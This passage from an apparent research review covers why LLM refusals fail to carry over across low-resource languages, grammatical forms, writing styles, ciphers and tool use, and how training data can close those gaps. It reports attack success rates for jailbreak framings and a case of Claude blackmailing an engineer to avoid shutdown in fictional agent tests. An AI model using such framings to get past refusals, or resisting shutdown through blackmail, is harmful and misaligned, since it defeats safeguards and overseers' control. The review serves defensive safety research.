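The researchers compared this with two earlier steering methods. CAST adds a refusal signal when a prompt meets a learned condition, and AdaSteer adjusts how strongly it steers for each prompt. Both received the same extra data. The table shows selectivity in percentage points, averaged over the six low-resource languages.

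| Method | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No intervention | 15.3 | 60.1 | 26.6 | 34.0 |
| Classifier, high-resource data only | 38.6 | 75.6 | 19.0 | 44.4 |
| Classifier with target-language examples | 42.4 | 79.6 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| CAST | 15.4 | 63.0 | 22.5 | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 11.3 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 6.8 |

The classifier raised average selectivity by about 20 points. CAST did no better than leaving the models unchanged, and AdaSteer did much worse because it made them refuse more than half of the harmless prompts. The comparison somewhat understates AdaSteer's performance, which averaged about 29 points with its own published data. Llama improved only when the classifier had examples in the target language, so the right threshold doesn't always carry over from high-resource languages.

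The improvement extended beyond machine-translated prompts. On harmful prompts that native speakers had written or edited in Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau, refusal rates rose from 6–16% to 60–89%, depending on the model.

Aziz and colleagues also used a translated multiple-choice exam to check that the method didn't damage the models' general ability. Scores hardly changed, but they started at only 23% to 35%, and guessing among four options gives 25%, so the exam could not have shown much loss of ability. The low scores also suggest that the models understand these languages poorly, although the way the researchers ran the exam could have lowered the scores.

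Some of the remaining failures occurred because the classifier labelled harmful prompts harmless. In the others, the classifier flagged the prompt and the system added the direction, but the model still didn't refuse. These made up 6% of the remaining failures in Gemma, 50% in Llama and 68% in Qwen. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 84% of the harmful prompts to Qwen, but 52% of all the harmful prompts were flagged and still not refused. Lowering the classifier's threshold won't fix those cases. The model may be unable to write a clear refusal in Amharic, or the added direction may not trigger refusal in that language.

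### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

The harmless prompts in the 23-language study are ordinary instructions on unrelated subjects, so a score could separate them from harmful prompts by picking up alarming topics or phrasing, without representing harm as such. To test this, Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained a classifier on Qwen's activations for English prompts and applied it to nine other languages. They measured how well it separated harmful prompts from ordinary instructions and from harmless prompts worded like harmful requests. The table gives the AUC for English and five of the other languages.

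| Language | Ordinary harmless prompts | Harmless prompts that sound harmful |
|---|---:|---:|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 |

Aziz and colleagues found that the signal seems to survive translation almost perfectly when the harmless prompts are ordinary ones. When harmless and harmful prompts are worded similarly, it weakens in Telugu and Swahili and nearly vanishes in Amharic, where the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.60. Results were similar for Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model.

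Part of the result in the easy comparison came from prompt length rather than harm. Length alone distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.53 in the harder comparison.

Poor translation could also erase the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. To check this, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. The Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese translations were about equally good, but the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. Translation quality therefore can't explain the Telugu result. It may explain some of the drop in Amharic, which had the worst translations of the nine languages. The AUC also tended to fall more in languages whose words are split into many tokens, but nine languages are too few to separate that effect from a general lack of training data.

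The calibrated classifier's selectivity of 54.5 comes from tests with ordinary harmless prompts. It might do much worse on harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as an Amharic question that mentions killing a computer process, and users would experience that as over-refusal.

#### Signals specific to a language

A classifier trained on English can fail in Swahili even if the model represents harm in Swahili, because the model may represent it in a different direction. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) trained a separate classifier for each of 18 languages, pairing every harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar length and structure. The AUC was at least 0.85 in all but the lowest-resource group of languages, even where the models often failed to refuse. In Yoruba and Zulu, it approached chance in the models' later layers. This suggests that models miss the harm in some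 languages and recognize it but answer anyway in others.

Swahili was among the languages with a strong signal, but the English-trained classifier reached only 0.79 on it, so the model may represent harm in Swahili partly differently than in English. However, a classifier trained in the same language can learn to separate some harmful requests from their harmless twins by vocabulary. For example, one pair contrasts a letter that incites violence with one that encourages peace.

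Ifebi and colleagues also measured the angle between the English harm signal and those of other languages, where 0 degrees means the same direction and 90 degrees means no overlap. The angle was 40 to 65 degrees for the highest-resource group of languages and about 85 to 90 for the lowest. These angles probably overstate the differences. With thousands of dimensions and only 770 prompts, many directions separate the examples almost equally well, so even two classifiers for the same language could have very different directions.

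### How much of the English signal remains

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached the most pessimistic conclusion. They tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen models in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For each language, they calculated the difference *d* between harmful and safe prompts and measured how much of the English difference it reproduced:

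retained share = (*d* in the other language · *d* in English) / (*d* in English · *d* in English) × 100%

The retained share is the gap between the average scores of harmful and safe prompts in another language, divided by the same gap in English. If the gap is 10 in English and 1 in Hausa, the retained share is 10%. It was below 10% for almost every combination of model and language, and often negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

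The researchers also had native speakers rewrite the translated prompts to suit the local culture. The literal translations and the rewrites had nearly the same *d*, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, where 1 means an identical direction, so unfamiliar cultural references can't be the main reason for the weak signal.

The model may still be able to separate the two groups of prompts when the retained share is small. With a gap of 1 between the groups, the scores would separate them almost perfectly if prompts within each group varied by only 0.1, but the groups would overlap heavily if they varied by 5. The AUC accounts for this variation, while the retained share does not.

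That can't explain the negative values, which mean that harmful prompts scored lower on average than safe ones. Here the results do conflict with those of Aziz and colleagues, who studied Amharic and Swahili in the same versions of Qwen and Llama and found that harmful prompts scored higher. The two teams read Llama at layers 16 and 10, but Qwen at neighbouring layers, 16 and 15.

The safe prompts are a more likely cause. Aziz and colleagues translated the same safe prompts into every language, while Oppong and colleagues took theirs from unrelated datasets. The English ones, for example, came from a collection of prompts for safety research, and the Twi ones from a set of parallel English and Twi texts. Each *d* therefore also includes other differences between the harmful prompts and that dataset, such as subject and style. These differences would make the languages look disconnected even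 if the model represented harm identically in all of them.

The outputs are clearer evidence of weak comprehension. When the researchers asked Qwen a question in Twi, it replied in French that the question seemed to be in Wolof. Native speakers also reported corrupted script in Amharic and frequent repetition in Twi. Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and accept that splitting Amharic words into many tokens probably distorts their measurements.

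### What decoding and steering can prove

If a classifier can detect harm from a model's activations, the activations contain that information, but the model doesn't necessarily use it. Activations also contain information about a prompt's length, which helped separate the easy sets but isn't a reason to refuse. Balani and Panda cite research that found separate directions for harm and refusal, so a model can represent a prompt as harmful and still comply.

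Removing a direction is a stronger test, because if refusals then disappear, they depended on something in that direction. But the test only covers prompts that the model already refuses, so we learn little from it about why Qwen answers in Tajik.

Making a model refuse by adding a direction doesn't prove that the direction represents harm, because a large enough push can make a model refuse almost anything. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete questions and of requests beyond the model's abilities. Many of the directions were quite different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding any of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in nearly the same proportions.

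The repair by Aziz and colleagues has this limitation. They set the size of the push as follows:

λ = upper quartile of harmful scores − lower quartile of harmless scores

Both quartiles come from high-resource languages, where a push of this size would move a typical harmless prompt past three-quarters of the harmful ones. When a model refuses an Amharic request after such a push, the refusal shows that the model can still refuse in Amharic, but not that it had detected the harm, because the classifier identified the harm.

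Researchers could test the explanation directly by taking requests that a model refuses in English but not in Swahili, and raising each request's Swahili score only to the level of its English score. If the model then refused the Swahili requests, and a push of the same size in a random direction did not make it refuse, the low score would be a likely cause of the failure to refuse.

### Do the two sides conflict?

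The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Aziz and colleagues claim that many failures can't be explained by the model having no information about harm, and they accept that some languages may need better representations. Balani and Panda found a signal that is strong enough for easy comparisons but too weak for hard ones. Both can be right about the same model. They disagree about whether success on the easy comparisons is enough to call the representation intact, and Balani and Panda have the better evidence on that point.

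The balance also varies from case to case. Gemma refused 86% of the harmful prompts in Swahili. With the calibrated classifier it refused 97%, and under 4% of the harmless ones, so a threshold that was slightly too high seems to have been most of the problem. Qwen in Amharic, by contrast, refused only 4% of the harmful prompts. Its signal was close to chance in the harder comparison, and most of the prompts that the classifier flagged still went unrefused after the push, so adjusting the threshold would fix only a small part of the problem. Balani and Panda did not test Gemma, so its signal in Swahili might also weaken when harmless prompts sound harmful.

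When requests involve tools, the model seems more likely to detect the harm and answer anyway than to miss it. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) could still detect harm in these requests, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.91, even as refusals changed. Weak comprehension is a less likely explanation here than in Amharic or Yoruba, because the requests don't require the model to understand a language it barely knows.

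## What training data closes the gaps?

Adding safety examples in a form missing from the original data usually closes most of the gap for that form. A few hundred examples can be enough, but the model often starts refusing more harmless requests. The experiments so far cover grammar, writing style, fictional framings, languages and, to a small extent, tools. None of them included training on harmful requests written in JSON or YAML, so the evidence that doing so would help is indirect.

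Training experiments are also the best test of mismatched generalization. If that explanation is right, adding training examples in a format, encoding or language missing from the safety data should help more than adding the same number in one the model already handles. Recalibrating refusals at inference time, as the classifier for low-resource languages does, can't test this because it doesn't train the model.

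### Adding the missing grammar

In an early experiment, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024, *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered none of 100 harmful requests in their original form. When they put the requests in the past tense and tried each one up to 20 times, it answered 74%.

Each version of the training data contained 394 past-tense requests, all answered with the same one-sentence refusal, and a different number of ordinary conversations. The past-tense requests were made from 50 of the 100 harmful requests, and the model was tested on the other 50.

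| Refusals as a share of the training data | Past-tense requests answered | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The number of refusals stayed the same in every row, while the number of ordinary conversations ranged from about 19,300 in the 2% row to about 900 in the last row. The 2% row is the best evidence that the model learned to refuse harmful requests specifically, because the attack success rate fell by 50 points while refusals of harmless requests rose by only three. In the lower rows, much of the improvement could come from the model becoming more cautious about all requests.

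The harmless requests were not in the past tense, so this test would miss a model that had started refusing ordinary history questions. A second model trained on 394 more present-tense refusals would have shown how much the tense itself mattered.

In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for grammar in general. They first wrote 100 harmful requests in eight grammatical forms and tested them on 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Every model was most vulnerable to conditional sentences. With ten attempts at each request, the attack success rate was 15 to 71 percentage points higher for conditionals than for commands.

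Post-training data could explain this. Among the English prompts in Olmo 3's instruction-tuning data that ended in a command or a question, 87% ended in a command. To test this explanation, Klerings and colleagues trained the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on three versions of the same data: one without safety examples, one with safety requests written as commands, and one with the same requests in varied grammar. Safety examples made up only 1% of the data in the two versions that had them. The table shows the attack success rate over ten attempts.

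| Form of the harmful request | No safety examples | Commands only | Varied grammar |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Noun phrase | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Question, present tense | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Question, past tense | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Question, future tense | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Question, passive | 76% | 49% | 13% |

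Refusals learned from commands partly carried over to every other form. The average rate across all eight forms fell from 66% to 41% after training on commands, and to 12% after training on varied grammar. This is strong evidence for mismatched generalization, since the two safety sets contained the same requests and differed in wording.

The model trained on varied grammar did worse on harmful commands, answering 23% of them while the other model refused them all. Klerings and colleagues suggest that this happened because the varied set contained fewer harmful commands, and because the other 99% of the data still consisted mostly of commands that the model learned to follow. A developer should therefore add new forms without cutting examples of the most common one. Scores for knowledge, mathematics and following instructions hardly changed, but the main comparison did not include over-refusal.

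Klerings and colleagues also looked for the cause inside Gemma 2 2B and found a feature that responds to commands. Strengthening it made the model refuse every harmful request it had previously answered that was not phrased as a command, compared with only 18% when they strengthened random features. Strengthening the command feature also made the model refuse about half to two-thirds of the borderline harmless requests it had answered. Gemma's refusals therefore depended partly on grammar, as the surface-cue explanation predicts. The researchers present their varied data as a test of the cause, because any dataset will have other biases they did not balance.

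### Matching the style of harmless examples

Harmless training data can also create a gap. A model trained on thousands of harmless requests for lists and no harmful ones may learn to treat a request for a list as a sign that it should help.

*When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 2,134 harmful requests with and without a style phrase such as "create a list of", keeping the topic the same. Thirty-two of the models gave harmful answers more often when the phrase was present. Removing the phrase can leave a bare topic that doesn't ask for anything, which might explain part of the difference, but the effect also appeared when the researchers added artificial style phrases. In the OLMo models, whose training data is public, the phrases that led to harmful answers were more common in the instruction-tuning data than the phrases that did not.

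The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless instructions that asked for lists or poems. The attack success rate against the model rose most when the harmful requests asked for the same style as the training data. Replacing some of those instructions with versions without a style phrase reduced the increase.

Their remedy, SafeStyle, adds safety examples in the same style as the harmless data. They added 50 such examples to 10,000 harmless instructions. The table shows, in percentage points, how much training changed the success rate of attacks on Llama in each style.

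| Style of training and test requests | No safety examples | Safety examples in mixed styles | Safety examples in the matching style |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| List | +28 | −3 | −4 |
| Poem | +39 | +17 | −2 |
| News story | +34 | +5 | −8 |
| Legal document | +57 | +10 | −9 |
| Shakespearean English | +13 | −7 | −34 |
| Code | +36 | −2 | −8 |

Safety examples in mixed styles prevented most of the increase for lists and code but left sizeable increases for poems and legal documents. Safety examples in the matching style prevented the increase in every style. Xiao and colleagues checked usefulness by comparing the answers given to ordinary instructions, which would reveal little about whether the model refuses harmless requests that sound harmful.

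SafeStyle mostly keeps later training from weakening refusals that a model already has. The same reasoning may still apply to a developer's first round of post-training. A model trained on many harmless examples of tool use, as Olmo 3 was, could learn to act whenever tools are present. This could happen without any harmful-looking data, so developers could easily overlook it.

### Giving harmful and harmless requests the same forms

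The opposite mistake is to add a new form only to the harmful examples. If every request set in a novel gets a refusal during training, the model can do well by refusing anything set in a novel. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* tries to prevent this by putting harmful and harmless requests into the same seven "wrappers". Most of these are framings, such as academic research, fiction or a persona, while one restricts the wording of the answer and none is a serialization format.

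The training set contains 250 harmful requests, each in all seven wrappers and in two plain versions, and 500 harmless requests in the same seven wrappers:

250 × (7 + 2) + 500 × 7 = 5,750 examples

For each wrapped request, the model learns to restate the plain request and then give its original answer to it. The researchers don't need a stronger model to write the answers, but they check that the harmless requests received helpful ones.

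They developed two ways to use this data. The safety-first route trains on all 5,750 examples, then trains again on the harmful ones together with the 500 harmless requests in plain form. The consistency route trains on three versions of a request at a time and adds two penalties. For each version, it calculates a refusal score at the point where the model begins its answer:

*s* = highest score for a word that starts a refusal − highest score for a word that starts an answer

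A positive *s* means the model is leaning towards refusal. If *s̄* is the average over the three versions, the penalties are:

consistency loss = average of (*s* − *s̄*)²

anchor loss = max(0, *m* − *s̄*) for a harmful request, or max(0, *m* + *s̄*) for a harmless one

total loss = ordinary training loss + 0.3 × (consistency loss + anchor loss)

The margin *m* is 5 in the main experiment. Suppose three versions of a harmful request score 6, 4 and −1. Their average is 3, so the consistency loss is (9 + 1 + 16) / 3, or about 8.7. The anchor loss is 5 − 3 = 2. Training pushes the three scores closer together and raises their average to at least 5. A model could eliminate the consistency loss by refusing everything, but the anchor loss for harmless requests discourages that.

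The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. The middle column averages refusals over five rewritten versions of a harmful test set, and the last column uses harmless requests that sound harmful.

| Training | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 22.1% | 25.7% |
| Plain refusal tuning | 36.0% | 78.9% |
| Wrapped harmful requests only | 38.7% | 65.6% |
| Wrapped harmful and harmless requests, without restating | 43.6% | 76.0% |
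| Full 5,750 examples, with restating | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| Safety-first route | 63.7% | 56.0% |
| Consistency route | 46.7% | 17.4% |

Plain refusal tuning had the worst trade-off with over-refusal, raising refusals by 14 points on harmful requests and 53 points on harmless ones. Only the consistency method made Qwen refuse harmful requests more often and harmless ones less often, and it needed both the consistency loss and the anchor loss to do so. With the consistency loss alone, the model refused 74.5% of the harmless requests, and with the anchor loss alone it refused 48.7%.

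The results give less support to the idea that wrapping harmless training requests as well as harmful ones teaches the model not to treat a wrapper as a reason to refuse. Over-refusal increased when the harmless requests were wrapped but the model wasn't asked to restate them. However, the harmless test requests had no wrappers, so the test could not show whether the model had stopped refusing because of the wrapper. A direct test would have used wrapped harmless requests.

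One of the five rewritten test sets used a letter-shifting cipher that was not in the training data. With the consistency route, Qwen's refusal rate on this set rose from 10% to 97%. Its average over the other four sets rose only from 25% to 34%, compared with 57% for the safety-first route. The cipher result could mean that refusal carried over to a new encoding, or that Qwen learned to refuse any unusual text, as Llama appeared to do in an earlier test with encoded prompts. The researchers did not report how often Qwen refused harmless requests in the cipher, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

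Results on 15 attack methods left out of the training data give better evidence of carry-over. Averaged over Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, the attack success rate fell from 47.2% to 9.7% with the safety-first route and to 12.4% with the consistency route. Training on varied framings can therefore help with some unfamiliar ones.

The low over-refusal is less dependable. In Llama-3.1-8B, the consistency route raised refusals of harmful requests from 30.5% to 42.2%, but it also raised refusals of harmless ones from 30.9% to 38.9%. In Qwen, changing the margin from 5 to 10 raised over-refusal from 17.4% to 61.3%. A developer would have to tune this method for each model.

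A simpler approach is to train a model to give the same answer to two versions of a prompt. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller open models. The model first answers a clean prompt, and then learns to give that answer when the prompt also contains distracting text. A second version of the method makes the internal activations match instead:

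activation loss = average squared distance between the activations for the two prompts

Both versions of the method made Gemini less susceptible to such text, and matching the answers worked better for harmful requests. Because the model writes its own training answers, a developer can update them whenever the refusal policy or the model changes. Irpan and colleagues note that the method doesn't teach new good behaviour. If the model wrongly answers the plain request, training will spread that mistake to the other version of the request.

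### Training in more languages

Safety data in many languages helps some models more than others. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* introduces RefusEU, a set of preference comparisons in 12 European languages, each pairing a refusal with a harmful answer to the same request. The researchers trained 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, from which other developers had removed the refusal direction, on different parts of the set. The table shows the attack success rate on new requests. The last column covers Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, which have less training text than the other six languages.

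| Training data | Examples | 8B, all languages | 70B, all languages | 70B, six smaller languages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 59.4% | 67.9% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5% | 5.1% | 9.1% |
| Six larger languages | 17,334 | 3.2% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 3.5% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Training on English examples alone removed most of the harmful answers in every language, which fits the finding that many languages share one refusal direction. For the larger model, training on examples in all 12 languages removed most of the rest. In Slovenian, for example, the rate of harmful answers was 19.8% after training on English and 1.5% after training on all 12 languages.

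The smaller model had a lower rate of unsafe answers after English-only training than after training on all 12 languages. But English-only training also made it answer in the wrong language more often. In German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, the share of answers in the user's language fell by nearly 40%. English refusals count as safe here even if the user can't read them.

The training sets also differ in size, so some of the larger model's improvement could come from having 12 times as many examples. The smaller model's single-language runs avoid this problem because each used about the same number of examples. Training on English left an average attack success rate of 2.5% across the 12 languages, while training on Latvian left an average of 20.8% and a rate of 35% in English. So refusal training seems to generalize better from a language the model knows well.

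These models had learned to refuse before their refusals were removed, and restoring a behaviour may be easier than teaching it for the first time. RefusEU also contains only refusals, with no examples of answering harmless requests. General knowledge scores barely changed, but they don't measure whether a model has begun to refuse harmless questions in Polish.

#### Using English as a guide

When a developer translates safety data into a low-resource language, translation errors can weaken it. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, reduce this problem by using the model's behaviour in English as a target. They measure how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one:

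reward gap = log probability of the safe answer / its length − log probability of the unsafe answer / its length

In Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili, where the model hardly preferred the safe answer at all. The attack success rates on the same requests were 9% and 57%. MPO trains the gap in each language to match the one in English, and adds a second term to keep the model's English activations from changing:

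loss = (β × gap in the other language − original gap in English)² + squared change in the English activations

The constant β adjusts the scale. With β = 1, the first term for Swahili would start at (0.05 − 1.58)², or about 2.3, and fall to zero when the gaps matched.

Zhao and colleagues translated 100 preference comparisons into six languages, for a total of 700 including the English originals. They compared MPO with other training methods on the same data, including DPO, a standard method for preference comparisons. The table shows Llama's attack success rate on a separate test.

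| Training | English | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili | Average of six languages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 14.6% | 16.8% | 49.5% | 37.8% | 31.9% |
| DPO | 6.4% | 2.5% | 22.9% | 37.1% | 14.7% |
| MPO | 2.2% | 1.9% | 12.4% | 10.8% | 6.0% |

DPO barely changed the rate of successful attacks in Swahili, so translated data alone was not enough there. MPO cut that rate by more than two-thirds with the same 700 comparisons. But the test counts irrelevant answers as successful attacks, so some of this improvement may come from the model writing clearer refusals. Scores for knowledge, mathematics and conversation stayed about the same, but they don't measure over-refusal.

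MPO depends heavily on its correction for answer length. Without it, the average attack success rate rose to 45.1%, which is higher than before training.

#### When multilingual safety data backfires

More data can also make a model less safe. For *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues collected about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and had OpenAI's o1-mini answer them. They then trained three smaller models to imitate its answers. On the benchmark that Zhao and colleagues used for the results above, o1-mini gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of the prompts.

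The attack success rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% in Gemma-2-2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% in Qwen3-8B. It also rose from 12.5% to 13.9% in Llama-3-8B, but that change was not statistically significant. All three models' scores in school mathematics fell by about 5 to 8 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues blame part of the damage on "boundary" answers, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully instead of refusing. A language model classified 33% of o1-mini's answers as boundary answers. A small model that copies them may learn to engage with harmful prompts without learning where to stop. When the researchers removed these answers, the attack success rates of two of the models fell below their original levels.

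That result supports their explanation, though they describe it as preliminary. Xiao and colleagues found that ordinary further training can also weaken refusals, so it may have caused some of the damage. Training the same models for equally long on unrelated harmless data would help separate the two causes.

This seems to conflict with OpenAI's newer safety training, which rewards careful partial answers. The results may differ because OpenAI scores each answer its own model writes, whereas the smaller models here were only trained to imitate finished answers. A developer who trains a model on a stronger model's answers should test it before assuming it has learned the stronger model's judgement.

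### Safety data for tool use

Chat examples can improve behaviour with tools, but not reliably. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that most of the data Anthropic used to teach Claude 4 harmless behaviour consisted of ordinary chats without tools. They now think the shortage of examples with tools was largely responsible for Claude's bad behaviour in fictional tests where it acted as an agent and could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

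Researchers tested whether the format mattered by adding tool descriptions to existing training conversations with harmful requests. They also made the system prompts longer and more varied. The tools were never useful for the task, and the users' messages stayed the same. Models trained with some of these conversations improved faster on the agent tests than models trained only on the originals. The effect was small but statistically significant. Because the tools and system prompts changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

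The content of chat data mattered more. In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the agent tests. Training on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests reduced this only to 15%, but examples with better explanations of the model's choices reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller set of ordinary chats, in which users asked for advice about ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. Missing tool examples therefore can't be the whole explanation, since these chats largely fixed the problem without any. However, the tests measured what the model would do to pursue a goal, and a model that refuses to blackmail someone may still help a user with a harmful request.

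In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open models a tool for fetching web pages and asked them to use a particular page for a harmful task. The models called the tool for 8% to 90% of these requests, and for at least 95% of harmless requests to summarize the same pages. The researchers then trained models to refuse in plain text, with no tool examples. In the three cases where a model kept using the tool for harmless requests, it made fewer calls for harmful ones, but still made some. The researchers used only one training recipe and ran it once in each case, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

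This shows that refusals learned in text can carry over to tool calls to some extent, but fewer tool calls do not always mean fewer harmful answers. Before any extra training, Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to 67% of harmful requests, mostly from its own knowledge, even though it called the tool for only 8% of them. Nawal and colleagues therefore score the final answer whether or not the model called the tool.

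*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that tool use weakened refusals on three benchmarks in models that process images, and it recommends training with tools present. Its own remedy, which requires no training, is to repeat the user's original request and image just before the final answer. This restored some of the refusals, perhaps because the harmful request had become less prominent among the tool results.

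### A design for the training data

These results suggest how a developer could build safety data for many forms. The numbers below are only a starting point, since nobody has established how many examples each form needs.

The developer would write 300 pairs of requests, each with one harmful request and a similar harmless one. For example, a request for a forged doctor's note might be paired with a request for a letter asking a doctor for a genuine one. The developer would use 200 pairs for training and 100 for testing. Each training request would appear in six forms: English prose with varied grammar, JSON, YAML, a table, Hindi, and a chat with tools.

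200 pairs × 2 requests × 6 forms = 2,400 examples

Both requests in a pair appear in every form, so the form alone does not indicate whether to refuse or comply. The developer would add these examples to the existing safety data, to keep plain English commands well represented, and then mix all of it with a much larger amount of ordinary data.

The answers need as much care as the requests. For most forms, the model's own answer to the plain request can serve as the target once someone has checked it. Refusals should give a reason, because *Refuse without Refusal* found that bare refusals caused more over-refusal. If a program accepts only JSON, the refusal has to be valid JSON with a field for the reason. In chats with tools, the model should make the right tool call for the harmless request and no call for the harmful one. Each request should also have a version without tools, as in the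 benchmark by Gupta and colleagues, but the wording should be the same in both versions.

| Part of the design | Evidence for it | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Safety examples in each missing form | Helped with grammar, writing style and languages | JSON, YAML and tables |
| Harmless requests in the same forms | Part of the shared-wrapper method, which reduced over-refusal in one model with extra penalties | Whether it prevents over-refusal within each form |
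| The model's own answers as targets | Helped with distracting text and framings | Data formats and low-resource languages |
| Refusals inside a required format | Many models use a refusal option when they have one | Whether training makes smaller models use it |
| Harmful requests in chats with tools | Unused tools and varied prompts slightly improved agent behaviour | How much refusal examples with real tool choices add to chat data |

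The developer should keep some forms, such as XML, TOML and Bengali, out of training and use them only for testing. It could then send the 100 test pairs in both the trained and the reserved forms. If refusals improve only in the trained forms, the developer will have to keep adding forms as users adopt them. Harmless requests in each form would show whether the model understands it, since safety examples can't do much in a language the model barely understands.

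The developer should also train a second model on the same 200 pairs. The first model should see each request in six forms, with two wordings per form, and the second should see it in 12 wordings of English prose, so that both train on 4,800 examples. If the two models refuse harmful JSON requests equally well, the extra safety data explains the improvement, rather than the format. If the first model refuses clearly more harmful JSON requests without refusing more harmless ones, the missing format was a cause of the gap.

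## Does reasoning about a request before answering help refusals carry over?

Models trained to reason about safety before answering refuse some unfamiliar kinds of harmful request much more often than models trained only to refuse. The improvement is uneven, and some reasoning models identify a request as harmful and then answer it anyway. Few of the experiments tested data formats or encodings, so most of the evidence comes from other changes to the form of a request.

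If a model first restates a request in plain words and compares it with a written policy, the request's original form should matter less. Given the table that asks for a fake doctor's note, a reasoning model could write that the user wants a forged medical document, recall that its policy prohibits forgery, and refuse. If mismatched generalization causes the format gap, the restatement should help because it turns an unfamiliar request into the kind of sentence that safety training covered. The models in *Refusing Intent, Not Form* learned to do part of this by restating each request before answering it.

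For this to work, the model has to restate the request correctly, judge it correctly and then act on its judgement. If each of these succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the model will refuse only about 86% of harmful requests:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

A model that barely understands Amharic will often fail at the restatement, so reasoning can't do much about weak comprehension.

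### Training a model to reason with guidelines

From sampling many answers to each request, Wang and colleagues concluded that Llama-3.1-8B knew enough to refuse rewritten requests, but that training on short refusals hadn't taught it to use this knowledge consistently. Their remedy, Safety Reasoning with Guidelines, creates new training examples in three steps:

1. The researchers give GPT-4o a harmful request and a set of guidelines. These tell it to reason step by step, reflect on its reasoning, score how safe that reasoning is from 0 to 1, and check the scores before answering.
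2. One model checks that the reasoning follows the guidelines, and another checks that the answer is a refusal. The researchers discard any example that fails either check.
3. They remove the guidelines from the prompt and train Llama on the request, the reasoning and the refusal.

If *x* is the request, *T* the reasoning and *y* the final answer, ordinary refusal training raises the probability *p*(*y* | *x*), while this method raises *p*(*T*, *y* | *x*). The prompt no longer contains the guidelines, so the model has to learn to produce that reasoning without them.

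The table shows attack success rates for the 8-billion-parameter model after training on 5,000 harmful and 30,000 harmless requests. In the "best of 64" column, an attack counts as successful only if all 64 answers were unsafe.

| Kind of request | Short refusals, one answer | Short refusals, best of 64 | Reasoning, one answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain harmful requests | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Known jailbreak prompts | 45.5% | 5% | 4% |
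| "Self Cipher" | 58% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50% | 20% | 17% |
| Persuasive arguments | 92% | 32% | 44% |

These figures come from the February 2025 version of the paper, which the team later published as *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*. A single answer from the reasoning model was safer than the best of 64 answers from the model trained on short refusals, except on persuasion. This supports the view that much of the necessary knowledge was already there.

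Self Cipher, a test from *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, is weak evidence about encodings because its prompts present ordinary text as if it were a cipher. Of the rewritten requests in the table, the past-tense ones come closest to changing only the form, and their attack success rate fell by about two-thirds.

Step-by-step reasoning alone worked against some attacks but not others. In a smaller experiment, it cut the success rate of Self Cipher prompts from 50% to 2.5%. Known jailbreak prompts still succeeded 30% of the time, barely less than the 31.5% after training on short refusals. Adding reflection and safety scores reduced that rate to 11%, and requiring a final check of the scores reduced it to 4.5%. In one example, a model without the final check gave its reasoning a safety score of 0 but still answered the harmful request. This suggests that the model also needed to learn to use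 its safety judgement when answering.

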